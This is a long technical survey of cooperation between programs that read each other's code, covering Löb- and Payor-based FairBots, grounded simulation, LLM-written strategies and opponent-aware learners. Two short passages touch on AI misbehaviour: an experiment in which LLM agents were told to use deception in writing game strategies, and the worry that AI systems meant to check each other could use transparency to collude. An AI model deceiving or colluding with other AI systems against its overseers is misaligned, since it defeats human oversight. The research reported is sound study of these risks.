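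Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, although each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science students and faculty members. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% wrongly expected the search for a proof to fail and the programs to defect.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *C* be any statement, and let □*C* mean "*C* has a proof". Löb's theorem is that if the axioms can prove □*C* → *C* ("if *C* has a proof, then *C* is true"), they can prove *C* itself. The axioms can therefore prove □*C* → *C* only for statements that they can also prove outright, even though this condition looks trivial.

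For two FairBots, let *A* mean that the first cooperates and *B* that the second does. Their code guarantees two things:

- □*A* → *B*, because the second program cooperates if there is a proof that the first will.
- □*B* → *A*, for the same reason.

A proof that both programs cooperate would include a proof that each does, so it would lead both to cooperate. In symbols, □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*). This implication can be proved from the axioms and the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore also be proved that both programs cooperate, and both programs find such a proof.

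The proof of Löb's theorem replaces the regress with a sentence Ψ that logicians can construct to refer to itself: "If Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate."

1. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so there is also a proof that Ψ has a proof.
2. Combining Ψ with the fact that Ψ has a proof gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. The programs find that proof, so they cooperate.
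4. Steps 1 to 3 establish that if Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate. This is exactly Ψ, so Ψ now has a proof.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The most deeply nested statement in this argument is that there is a proof that Ψ has a proof, which has two layers of provability. The argument needs no more layers because Ψ refers to itself.

FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so a proof that two FairBots will cooperate brings about the cooperation it predicts. Mutual defection may seem just as consistent, since two FairBots that found no proof would both defect. But they would defect only because their searches had failed, and a proof of defection would not cause either to defect.

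Unlike CliqueBots, two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also use different axioms, as long as the two sets share enough logic for Löb's argument to work.

### What extra modelling adds

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against CooperateBot.

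This additional modelling helps PrudentBot exploit a naive opponent, but two FairBots cooperate without it. Barasz and colleagues prove that a proof-based program needs some modelling of this kind to exploit CooperateBot and still cooperate with FairBot. A program that checks only how its opponent acts towards it gets the same information from a proof that FairBot cooperates as from a proof that CooperateBot does.

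PrudentBot needs axioms stronger than Peano Arithmetic for its second test. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, it must prove that FairBot cannot find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. This requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove anything. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

No single program of this type can cooperate with every suitable partner. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of programs called WaitFairBot, whose cooperation takes ever stronger axioms to prove. Any proof-based program in their framework that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot from some point in the series onwards. They omit the full proof for length. The requirement is unlimited only for a program that must cooperate with partners of every complexity, whereas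 two FairBots need only Löb's argument to cooperate.

### Limiting the length of proofs

The original FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs, so against DefectBot it would never finish. A practical version must stop after checking every proof of up to *k* characters. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for such programs, and the result appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

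Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate with each other". Let *f*(*k*) be a limit on proof length that increases with *k*, and write □_*f*(*k*) *p*(*k*) for "*p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters". Suppose the axioms can prove that, for every *k* above some number *k*₁,

□_*f*(*k*) *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*).

If *f*(*k*) eventually exceeds some constant multiple of log *k*, then the axioms can prove *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold *k*₂. For two bounded FairBots, *f*(*k*) is *k*, which easily meets the condition. The condition uses log *k* because a proof about these programs has to include *k*, and writing *k* takes about log *k* digits.

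Critch's theorem also requires a proof system that can describe any computable function, write large numbers compactly and use abbreviations. The system must verify its own proofs using a reasonable amount of resources, which corresponds to step 1 of Löb's argument.

"Sufficiently large" means large enough for the proof to fit within *k* characters. A single general proof of fixed length covers every *k* above the threshold. Applying it to a particular *k* adds a length that grows only with log *k*, so a large enough *k* leaves room for the complete proof, and both programs find it. Critch and colleagues illustrate the limit with a simpler task. A program can't prove in 10 characters that DefectBot will defect, but a billion characters should be ample in any reasonable proof language.

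The argument also works for programs that act at random. Critch and colleagues describe a FairBot that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with at least that probability. If *q* is at least one half and the limit is large enough, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 98% when *q* is 99%.

### How far the theorem is from practice

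Nobody knows how large the limit *k* must be for two bounded FairBots to cooperate. Levine (2026) lists this as an open problem in *Math for AI safety* and suggests starting by finding the smallest *k* at which two specific programs cooperate, using a weak proof system.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, confirmed the theorem for a specific proof system, using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They also weakened Critch's assumption that the length of a proof verifying another proof grows in proportion to the length of the original. They showed that cooperation still follows if it grows as fast as the sixteenth power of the original's length. But they proved only that a threshold exists, not its value, and they used mathematical argument to establish what the programs do because running the searches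 would be impractical.

The simplest proof search is too slow to be practical. Critch and colleagues' programs check every possible string in alphabetical order, so the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10^2000 strings of 1,000 characters. The depth of the reasoning is therefore a poor guide to how long the search will take. Löb's argument has only two layers of provability, but finding it could take a program longer than any computer could run.

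Critch and colleagues reply that programs can search in a better order. If both start with the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a tiny fraction of a second. This works only if their programmers already know the proof and have written the programs so that it applies to both, so some of the coordination happens before the game. The programs don't need identical code, however, as CliqueBots do. In 2022 Critch and colleagues conjectured that ordinary computers could run bounded FairBots with a well-directed search, but they left open how much the two programs could differ.

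When Barasz and colleagues considered whether their results meant that intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, they answered "no, not yet". Their reasons included the potentially enormous computations and their model's assumption that agents exchange code with perfect reliability.

### Payor's lemma

Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) uses a lemma by James Payor, instead of Löb's theorem, to prove that a group of programs will cooperate. It estimates that the resulting proofs are about a third as long or complex.

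Let *x* mean that every program in the group cooperates. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* calls the group trustworthy if □*x* → *x*, meaning that if there is a proof that they all cooperate, then they do. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy. Payor's lemma is that if the axioms prove □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, they also prove *x*.

| Step | In symbols | Reason |
|---|---|---|
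| 1 | *x* → (□*x* → *x*) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy by definition |
| 2 | □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*) | A proof of cooperation therefore yields a proof of trustworthiness |
| 3 | □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* | The programs cooperate if there is a proof of trustworthiness |
| 4 | □*x* → *x* | Steps 2 and 3 together show that the group is trustworthy |
| 5 | □(□*x* → *x*) | Step 4 now has a proof |
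| 6 | *x* | Steps 3 and 5 together show that the group cooperates |

Payor's proof needs no specially constructed sentence like Ψ, because the programs' own rule already contains the necessary self-reference. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the proof also avoids the step from "Ψ has a proof" to "there is a proof that Ψ has a proof". Critch's bounded theorem uses that step, which required an assumption about how much work it takes to verify proofs.

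The shorter argument requires a different program. The code of two FairBots directly guarantees only □*x* → *x*, the statement in step 4, and deriving *x* from it requires Löb's theorem. Programs that use Payor's lemma must instead test for trustworthiness. The lemma is also of interest because it might extend to programs that are uncertain about each other, in settings where Löb's theorem fails, a possibility raised in the online reference entry *Payor's Lemma*.

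### Small changes that reverse the outcome

Critch and colleagues' program CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") cooperates unless it can prove, within *k* characters, that its opponent will defect. When *k* is large, two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks more cooperative than FairBot because it cooperates by default and never defects against a cooperator. A proof that they will defect would make them defect, so Löb's argument applies with defection in place of cooperation. Each CUPOD gets 1, compared with 3 for each FairBot when two FairBots play each other.

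When a bounded FairBot meets a CUPOD with the same limit, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, so FairBot gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0. Critch and colleagues conjectured this but could not prove it. Duclaux and colleagues proved it with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and in their proof system it also turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

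Specialists have also misjudged these programs. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection, and they wrote that it would cooperate with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit, the program defects against every opponent. In logic, "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true whenever the program doesn't cooperate. A proof that the program defects therefore also proves this statement, whatever the opponent does, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

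Programs are harder still to analyse when their actions depend on another program's search failing. Showing that no proof of up to *k* characters exists may itself take more than *k* characters, and how many more is an open question in logic. PrudentBot has this problem when its proofs are limited in length, because it must show that its opponent's search fails against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that two bounded PrudentBots with the same large limit both cooperate if the necessary proof fits within that limit, and both defect otherwise. So a result that holds with no limit on proof length may fail under even a very large limit.

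### Opponents that resist proof

FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. It may therefore defect against an opponent that is certain to cooperate but whose code is too tangled for FairBot to find a proof in time. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage because it rewards programmers for writing code that others can check.

Many programs are hard to prove things about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that proving anything useful about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. It argues for programs that run their opponent's code instead, since these can deal with opponents they can't interpret. A short argument that FairBots cooperate may therefore be of little help to two neural networks, even if each can read all of the other's weights.

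Proofs also do not settle which equilibrium to choose. Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several good outcomes, programs modelled on FairBot and PrudentBot face a coordination or bargaining problem. In the Battle of the Sexes, two such programs could each be written to act on a proof of where the other will go, but their programmers would still have to decide which place the programs should try first.

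## Programs that simulate each other with a random stopping rule, 2019 to 2026

A program that can't prove anything about its opponent can still run the opponent's code. The obvious rule is to simulate the opponent and copy its action. As Caspar Oesterheld explained on AXRP, this works when only one player uses it. If Alice publishes such a program first, Bob gets 3 by submitting a program that cooperates and 1 by submitting one that defects.

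If both players use the rule, neither program ever acts. Alice's program runs Bob's to find out what to copy, Bob's runs Alice's for the same reason, and so on without end. Each simulation has to wait for the next one to finish, so none of them finishes, even on a faster computer.

### Stopping at random

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) kept such programs from simulating each other forever by having them sometimes act without simulating. This kind of rule is called grounding. His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies the result.

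The program is only a few lines long. When two copies play each other, each simulation has a chance ε of being the last. The last program to run cooperates, the program one level up does the same, and so on back to the real game. The chain ends with probability 1, so both copies always cooperate.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. In his program, the deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last. Other strategies for repeated two-player games can be converted into programs in the same way if they respond only to the opponent's last move. The programs keep properties of the original strategies, such as how far an opponent can exploit them.

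Each program repeats the action its simulation returns, so two copies always take the action that ends the chain. If they were grounded in defection instead, they would always defect, however many simulations they ran. Likewise, in the joint attack, two programs grounded in attacking always attack together. But if one is grounded in attacking and the other in staying out, with ε at 1/3, the first attacks 60% of the time and the second 40%, and they act differently in 52% of games. Nested simulation can let programs coordinate on a shared grounding action, but the programmers have to supply that action.

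### How many simulations cooperation takes

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an opponent that always defects gets 5 when grounded FairBot cooperates outright, which happens with probability ε, and 1 otherwise. Its average payoff is 5ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 4ε. If ε is below 1/2, this is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

An opponent that defects only sometimes is harder to deter, because the simulation and the real game use separate random numbers. Grounded FairBot may see cooperation in its simulation and then meet defection in the real game. If the opponent defects with probability *q*, grounded FairBot cooperates with probability 1 − (1 − ε)*q*, and the opponent's average payoff is

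3 + (3ε − 1)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*².

If ε is at most 1/3, neither of the added terms is ever positive, so defecting never raises a program's payoff. If ε is 0.4, always defecting yields only 2.6, but defecting one time in six yields 3.02. Any program's behaviour against grounded FairBot can be described by a value of *q*, so two copies of grounded FairBot are in equilibrium when 0 < ε ≤ 1/3.

The chance that a program's chain contains at least *n* nested simulations is (1 − ε)^*n*, and the mean number is (1 − ε)/ε.

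| ε | Mean number of nested simulations | Chance of at least 10 | Payoff to an opponent that always defects | Grounded FairBot's payoff against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 1.7% | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 9 | 35% | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 99 | 90% | 1.04 | 0.99 |

When ε is 1/3, two simulations are enough on average, and a third of chains contain none. Every chain is finite, but there is no maximum depth, because a chain of any length has some chance of going deeper. Lowering ε makes the chains longer. Two copies of the program always cooperate whatever the value of ε, so the extra simulations only limit what the program loses to defectors.

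Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, thought the long exchanges looked wasteful. Oesterheld agreed, and suggested that a clever compiler, the software that prepares a program to run, could analyse both programs first. It could detect that they will copy each other until one cooperates outright, and that copying cooperation always produces cooperation. The programs could then cooperate without running the simulations that define their behaviour.

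### Why a visible limit fails

A fixed limit would also stop the chain. Suppose each call carries a counter that starts at zero in the real game, and a program ten levels down cooperates without simulating. Two such programs halt and cooperate, but they are not in equilibrium, and would not be even with a limit of ten million levels. Either player could submit a program that defects when the counter is zero and otherwise behaves like the original. The opponent's program would simulate it at level one, where it cooperates, and would therefore cooperate in the real game, so the player who switched would get 5.

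Cooperation breaks down for the same reason in a prisoner's dilemma that repeats a known number of times, where players defect in the last round. In the simulated series, the real game is the last round, because no later program will observe it. If a repeated game instead has a chance ε of ending after each round, the players never know which round is the last, and defecting may always hurt them later. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* draws this parallel. A grounded program can't detect how many levels lie above it, so it can't distinguish a simulation from the real game, and any rule that makes it defect in one can also make it defect in the other.

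Random stopping therefore ends the chain of simulations and keeps an opponent from telling whether it is in the real game or a simulation. The opponent could still tell if it had other evidence, such as a clock or a record of which program had called it.

A random depth with a known maximum has a milder version of the same problem if programs can see how many levels remain. A program that sees the maximum number remaining must be in the real game, so it can safely defect. With ε at 1/3 and a maximum of 20 levels, this happens in only about one game in 3,300. If only one player exploits this, that player gains 0.0006 on average. An exact equilibrium would require having no maximum, but a maximum is workable if players would ignore such a small gain.

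### More than two players

A program with two opponents might need to simulate both. If it does so with probability 1 − ε, each call produces 2(1 − ε) new calls on average. At ε = 1/3, that means an average of 1.33 calls at the first level, 1.78 at the second and about 18 at the tenth, and half of the time the process never ends. At ε = 1%, it ends only about 1% of the time. Raising ε above 1/2 would prevent this, but then more than half of the time each program would act without simulating its opponents.

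Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is enough to sustain cooperation in some games. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma where each cooperator gives everyone 1 and each defector keeps 2, grounded programs that copy one random opponent are in equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3. A program can respond to a defection by defecting against everyone, so it doesn't matter who defected first.

In other games it does matter. Suppose the first player can punish the second or third only by taking money from one and giving it to the other. If her program simulates the second player and he defects, she can't tell which of the two to punish, because he may have defected unprovoked or to punish the third player for a defection in a deeper simulation.

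Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer solve this problem in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04.

1. Each program looks for the first number below ε. Here it is the fourth, so there are three earlier rounds to simulate.
2. The program simulates every player, including its own, with the first number removed from the list, then with the first two removed, and then with the first three removed.
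3. A program whose list starts with 0.04 acts without simulating anything.
4. The original program now has a complete history of three rounds and chooses its action in response.

All the simulations stop at the same number, so they can't multiply forever. They still multiply within that limit, and for small ε the average running time is infinite. But most of the calls are duplicates, because each round has only one distinct simulation per player. If the programs store and reuse results, the average running time is finite and grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε.

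With a shared list, the programs can follow any strategy for a repeated game, including those that depend on the whole history. This restores Tennenholtz's folk theorem almost completely. Simulating programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than her minimax payoff, including payoffs that players can reach only by coordinating their random choices.

The shared list requires some agreement before the game. Filan pointed out that the world has many public sources of random numbers, and players would have to choose the same one. They would also need to use the same ε for the exact parallel with repeated games, though programs with different values still halt. The programs in the proof punish anyone who makes random choices that the others can't reproduce. Oesterheld has mixed feelings about the folk theorem because it allows many outcomes that are barely better for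 a player than the worst punishment.

### What private randomness can't achieve

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program runs its simulations with its own. These simulations may be accurate on average, but two programs can get different results in the same game.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives the example of three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates both hire lawyers, all three get 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer isn't enough to stop a defector.

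With shared random numbers, the pirates can sustain full cooperation, because if one defects in a simulation, the other two both see it and both hire a lawyer. With private random numbers, the first pirate can profit by defecting with probability 3/4. His program can choose so that all of another pirate's simulations of him in a given game give the same result. Each of the others then sees a defection at most 3/4 of the time, independently of the other, so they both hire a lawyer in at most 9/16 of games. The first pirate gets at least 10.75 on average. The others would do slightly better by defecting in response, but he would still get about 10.66, more than his fair share of 10.

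Deeper simulation doesn't help. The researchers prove that without shared randomness, programs that rely only on running each other can't sustain full cooperation among the pirates, as long as no program can make the others run forever by choosing a different action. Morris identified the same obstacle for beliefs: two things can each be likely without being likely together. Each pirate may be well informed about the first pirate, but they also need to be informed at the same time.

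Private random numbers are enough to sustain any feasible payoffs above the minimax level in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. One example is the game where the first player moves money between the others.

In other games, several shallow simulations do better than one deep chain. The first player in a trust game has $3, which she can keep or send. If she sends it, it doubles, and the second player either keeps all $6 or returns $4. Suppose her program simulates his once and sends the money if he returns $4. He can then average $2.25 by keeping everything a quarter of the time, compared with $2 for always returning $4. If her program instead simulates his twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if he returns $4 both times, he earns the most by always returning $4. Her program simulates only one level deep,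 and his simulates nothing. Grounded programs with private random numbers can't sustain this outcome if they all build their histories in the standard way, however small ε is.

### Simulation meets proof

Two programmers who both want to cooperate might choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that grounded FairBot and proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other.

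1. If proof-based FairBot cooperates, grounded FairBot does too, either outright or by copying it.
2. If there is a proof that grounded FairBot will cooperate, proof-based FairBot cooperates.
3. So if there is a proof that grounded FairBot will cooperate, it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof. Proof-based FairBot finds it and cooperates, and so does grounded FairBot.

The proof-based program never runs its opponent, so this case involves no long chain of simulations. But grounded FairBot usually has to run its opponent's whole proof search, so a search that is too slow for one program is too slow for both. Oesterheld also ignores limits on proof length for simplicity.

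PrudentBot needs a small change, because it tests whether its opponent defects against DefectBot, and grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot accepts an opponent if it can prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and grounded FairBot cooperate with each other if θ is at most 1 − ε. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it doesn't cooperate with any of these programs.

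Like proof-based FairBot, grounded FairBot doesn't exploit CooperateBot. On AXRP, Oesterheld said this may be less naive than it seems, because an opponent might choose at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that exploits CooperateBot would then lose the second program's cooperation. He agreed with Filan that it usually makes sense to exploit unconditional cooperators in real tournaments, where many entries are badly written.

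### Language models that write and read strategies

People have found it hard to write programs that make good use of an opponent's code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which every program received its opponent's source code. The top three finishers ignored this code and played at random. Language models can write and interpret code, so researchers have begun to use them as players.

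Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could predict what a program would do. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, taken from a public library, would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model in the test, was right for 88% of programs after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and for 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that make random choices. The task required no nested modelling, because the opponent always cooperated.

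In a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program received the opponent's code as an input. There were ten runs of ten matches each, and after each match the agents could read the opponent's last program and write a new one. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to use deception where it helped. They ran the same experiment with the Coin Game, in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid and a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour.

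The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. The agents still paid attention to each other, since only about 10% of the later programs showed no link to the opponent's previous one. But they now did the modelling between matches instead of within the programs. The programs also became simpler in the prisoner's dilemma, where many ended up as variants of tit for tat, but more complex in the Coin Game. One deceptive agent wrote a program that tried each possible move, simulated the opponent's reply and chose the move with the best result, which is one level of simulation.

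Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which kinds of agent would spread if the more successful ones became more common. Agents that simply maximised their payoff took over in the Coin Game, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma either the non-deceptive or the deceptive agents could become established. The researchers describe the results as approximate program equilibria, but they compared only three kinds of agent, not every program a player might submit. Each match had ten rounds and the agents met repeatedly, so tit for tat could work without either agent reading the other's code. The experiment therefore gives little evidence on whether language models would cooperate in a single round by reading each other's programs.

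In Glass's game, each strategy is a short document in ordinary English instead of code. One player, the dictator, has 60 units of money and either shares it equally or keeps it all, and this choice may depend on the recipient's document. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and determines what the dictator's strategy implies. Glass ran all 81 pairings of nine strategies, including each strategy against itself.

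Mirror, which shares if and only if the recipient would share with it, scored highest at 59.06, and Selfish, which never shares, scored lowest at 40.43. A strategy that refuses to share with unconditional sharers came within 0.05 of Mirror, so the exact ranking at the top depends on which nine strategies took part. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged the same pairings, they agreed with the original decisions in 97.5% and 96.3% of cases, respectively.

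Mirror against Mirror creates the same loop as two programs that simply simulate each other. The two documents are consistent with either outcome, both sharing or both keeping the money, and Glass notes that no finite number of steps through the loop can settle which is right. The model doesn't get stuck, however, and decides that Mirror shares. The other two models must have decided the same, because the models disagreed only about other pairings.

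The cooperative result therefore comes from how the judge reads the documents, as Glass himself points out. A single model also interprets both players' strategies. If each player had its own model and the two models resolved the loop differently, one player would share and the other would keep the money.

Strategies can avoid the loop by not predicting how the recipient would respond to their own decision. One of the nine shares if copies of the recipient's strategy would share with each other, and another treats each recipient as that recipient would treat someone who always shares. These two scored 55.62 and 57.65, well above both Selfish and the strategy that always shares, which scored 48.08.

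### Partial transparency

Agents will often have only limited access to each other's workings. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program its opponent is, instead of the opponent's code. This is an ordinary program game if the true program has probability 1, and it reduces to the original game if the probabilities don't depend on what the opponent submits. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged as successful programs became more common. Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work could use the same information to collude.

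*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces programs with numbers that players can adjust gradually. The first player chooses θ₁ and the second chooses θ₂. The first then cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂) and the second with probability σ(θ₂ + γθ₁), where σ converts any number into a probability and 0 into one half. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number.

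Suppose both numbers are 0, so both players cooperate half the time. The first player loses 0.015 on average for each percentage point she adds to her own probability of cooperating, and gains 0.035 for each point added to the other player's. Increasing θ₁ raises the other player's probability γ times as much as her own, so she gains overall if 0.035γ is greater than 0.015, or γ is above 3/7. Players who make small adjustments to increase their own payoffs therefore move towards cooperation if γ is above 3/7 and towards defection if it is below. This threshold applies only near the starting point, and whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium requires a separate check.

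Each player's behaviour responds directly to the other's number, and neither predicts the other's predictions. Cooperation depends on the strength of that response, not on how many steps are nested. But the model imposes this coupling on both players, whereas a player in an ordinary program game could submit DefectBot, which ignores the opponent. Todorov and colleagues also tested neural networks that had to learn the coupling. Networks that started with coupling above the threshold reached high payoffs, but those that started with none did not reliably learn to cooperate.

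## Learning agents that anticipate each other's learning, 2018 to 2026

Most learning agents cannot read each other's code. They play a game, adjust their parameters slightly to raise their own payoff, and play again. Each agent's behaviour affects how its partner adjusts, so an agent may do better by anticipating its partner's learning. Depth here means the number of nested learning steps. An agent predicts how its partner will learn, and the partner may be doing the same.

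### Why independent learners defect

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, studied a prisoner's dilemma that repeats indefinitely. In each round, both players score −1 if they both cooperate and −2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the cooperator scores −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the other's by 2. A naive learner treats its partner's strategy as fixed and adjusts its own in whichever direction raises its score.

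Suppose the first agent cooperates with probability *r* after its partner cooperates, and always defects after its partner defects. The second agent cooperates with probability *q* in every round. In the long run, the first agent cooperates in a share *rq* of rounds, and the average payoffs are

- first agent: −2 − *rq* + 2*q*
- second agent: −2 − *q* + 2*rq*

The second agent gains from cooperating more only if *r*, the first agent's reciprocity, is above one half. But if *q* is fixed, reciprocity only lowers the first agent's payoff, so a naive learner reduces *r*. Once *r* falls below one half, the second agent reduces *q* as well, until it always defects. Each adjustment was correct given the partner's strategy at the time, but the agents end up with −2 each, when they could have had −1 each with *r* and *q* both at 1.

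Foerster and colleagues' agents each had five parameters, which set the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost complete defection.

### Anticipating one learning step

A LOLA agent calculates its payoff as it will be after its partner's next naive learning step, and takes into account that its own parameters affect that step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' parameters and *V*₁ and *V*₂ their expected payoffs. The first agent's update is

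Δθ₁ = δ ∇₁*V*₁ + δη (∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂*V*₂

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are slopes with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, δ is the agent's own step size and η is the step size it assumes for its partner. The first term is the naive update. In the second term, ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ measures how a change in the agent's parameters would alter the direction of its partner's learning, and ∇₂*V*₁ measures how much the agent would gain from that.

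In the simplified game, each unit of *r* raises the second agent's incentive to cooperate by 2, and each unit of *q* raises the first agent's payoff by 2 − *r*. A LOLA agent therefore changes *r* in proportion to −*q* + 2η(2 − *r*). If *r* and *q* are both one half, the agent increases its reciprocity when η is above 1/6 and reduces it when η is below 1/6. One step of anticipation can reverse the direction of learning, but only if the agent expects its partner to learn fast enough. In a single round with these payoffs, the second term would be zero because neither agent's cooperation changes what the other gains by defecting.

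Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round in the full game. Foerster and colleagues report that LOLA agents played tit for tat 81% of the time and naive learners 20.8%. The average payoffs are easier to interpret, since naive learners would have averaged about −1.8 if a fifth of their runs had ended in cooperation. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own colour, while naive learners took coins of any colour. The LOLA agents' share fell to about 60% when they had to infer their partner's parameters from its behaviour.

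Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its partner is a LOLA agent. The table gives the average payoff per round to the learner named in each row.

| Learner | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 | Not reported |

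Switching from naive learning to LOLA raises an agent's payoff against all three partners. Moving on to second-order LOLA lowers it against both partners tested. Against a LOLA partner, the second-order agent correctly models how its partner learns but still gets less than a first-order agent would. The comparison covers only one game and doesn't pair two second-order agents, but it gives no sign that agents would gain by competing to model each other more deeply.

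### More orders, and consistency

When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. A second-order agent is equally wrong about another second-order agent, and the same is true at every finite order. Willi and colleagues write the series in terms of losses *L*₁ and *L*₂, which the agents try to reduce, and a rate α that serves as both the actual and the assumed step size. If *h*₁⁽ⁿ⁾ and *h*₂⁽ⁿ⁾ are the agents' updates at order *n*, the first agent's next order is

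*h*₁⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = −α ∇₁ *L*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + *h*₂⁽ⁿ⁾)

and the second agent's follows the same pattern. Order 0 is naive learning and order 1 is LOLA. If the series converges, an agent that uses the limiting update assumes a partner that uses it too, so both are right. Willi and colleagues prove that the limit is consistent in this sense, provided that the relevant slopes of the updates converge as well as the updates themselves.

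The Tandem game shows how the series can fail to converge. One agent chooses *x* and the other *y*, and their losses are (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x* and (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y*. Each agent benefits from a larger number of its own, but a large total raises both losses. Naive learners settle where the total is 1, because neither can then gain by changing its number alone. At a learning rate of 1, an agent of order *n* changes its number by 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + *x* + *y*). Starting from a total of 1, that change is 0 at order 0, 4 at order 1, 12 at order 2 and 28 at order 3. Each LOLA agent raises its number because it expects its partner to lower its own in response, which Willi and colleagues call arrogant behaviour.

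Willi and colleagues prove that this arrogance persists in COLA, which trains the two updates to be consistent instead of working through the series. So the arrogance is not due only to LOLA's false assumption about its partner, which earlier researchers had blamed. At a rate of 1, for example, the updates are consistent if each agent changes its number by 1 − (*x* + *y*)/2. Each agent then predicts its partner's learning perfectly, expecting it to give up half a unit for every unit the agent adds for itself. This leads both to add one half when the total is 1, and they come to rest at a total of 2. If they share the total equally, each now has a loss of 2, compared with 0 for naive learners.

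Consistent updates are not unique either. Changing each number by −2 − 2(*x* + *y*) also satisfies the equations, so agents still have to choose between consistent updates. However, COLA usually found similar solutions when the researchers repeated its training.

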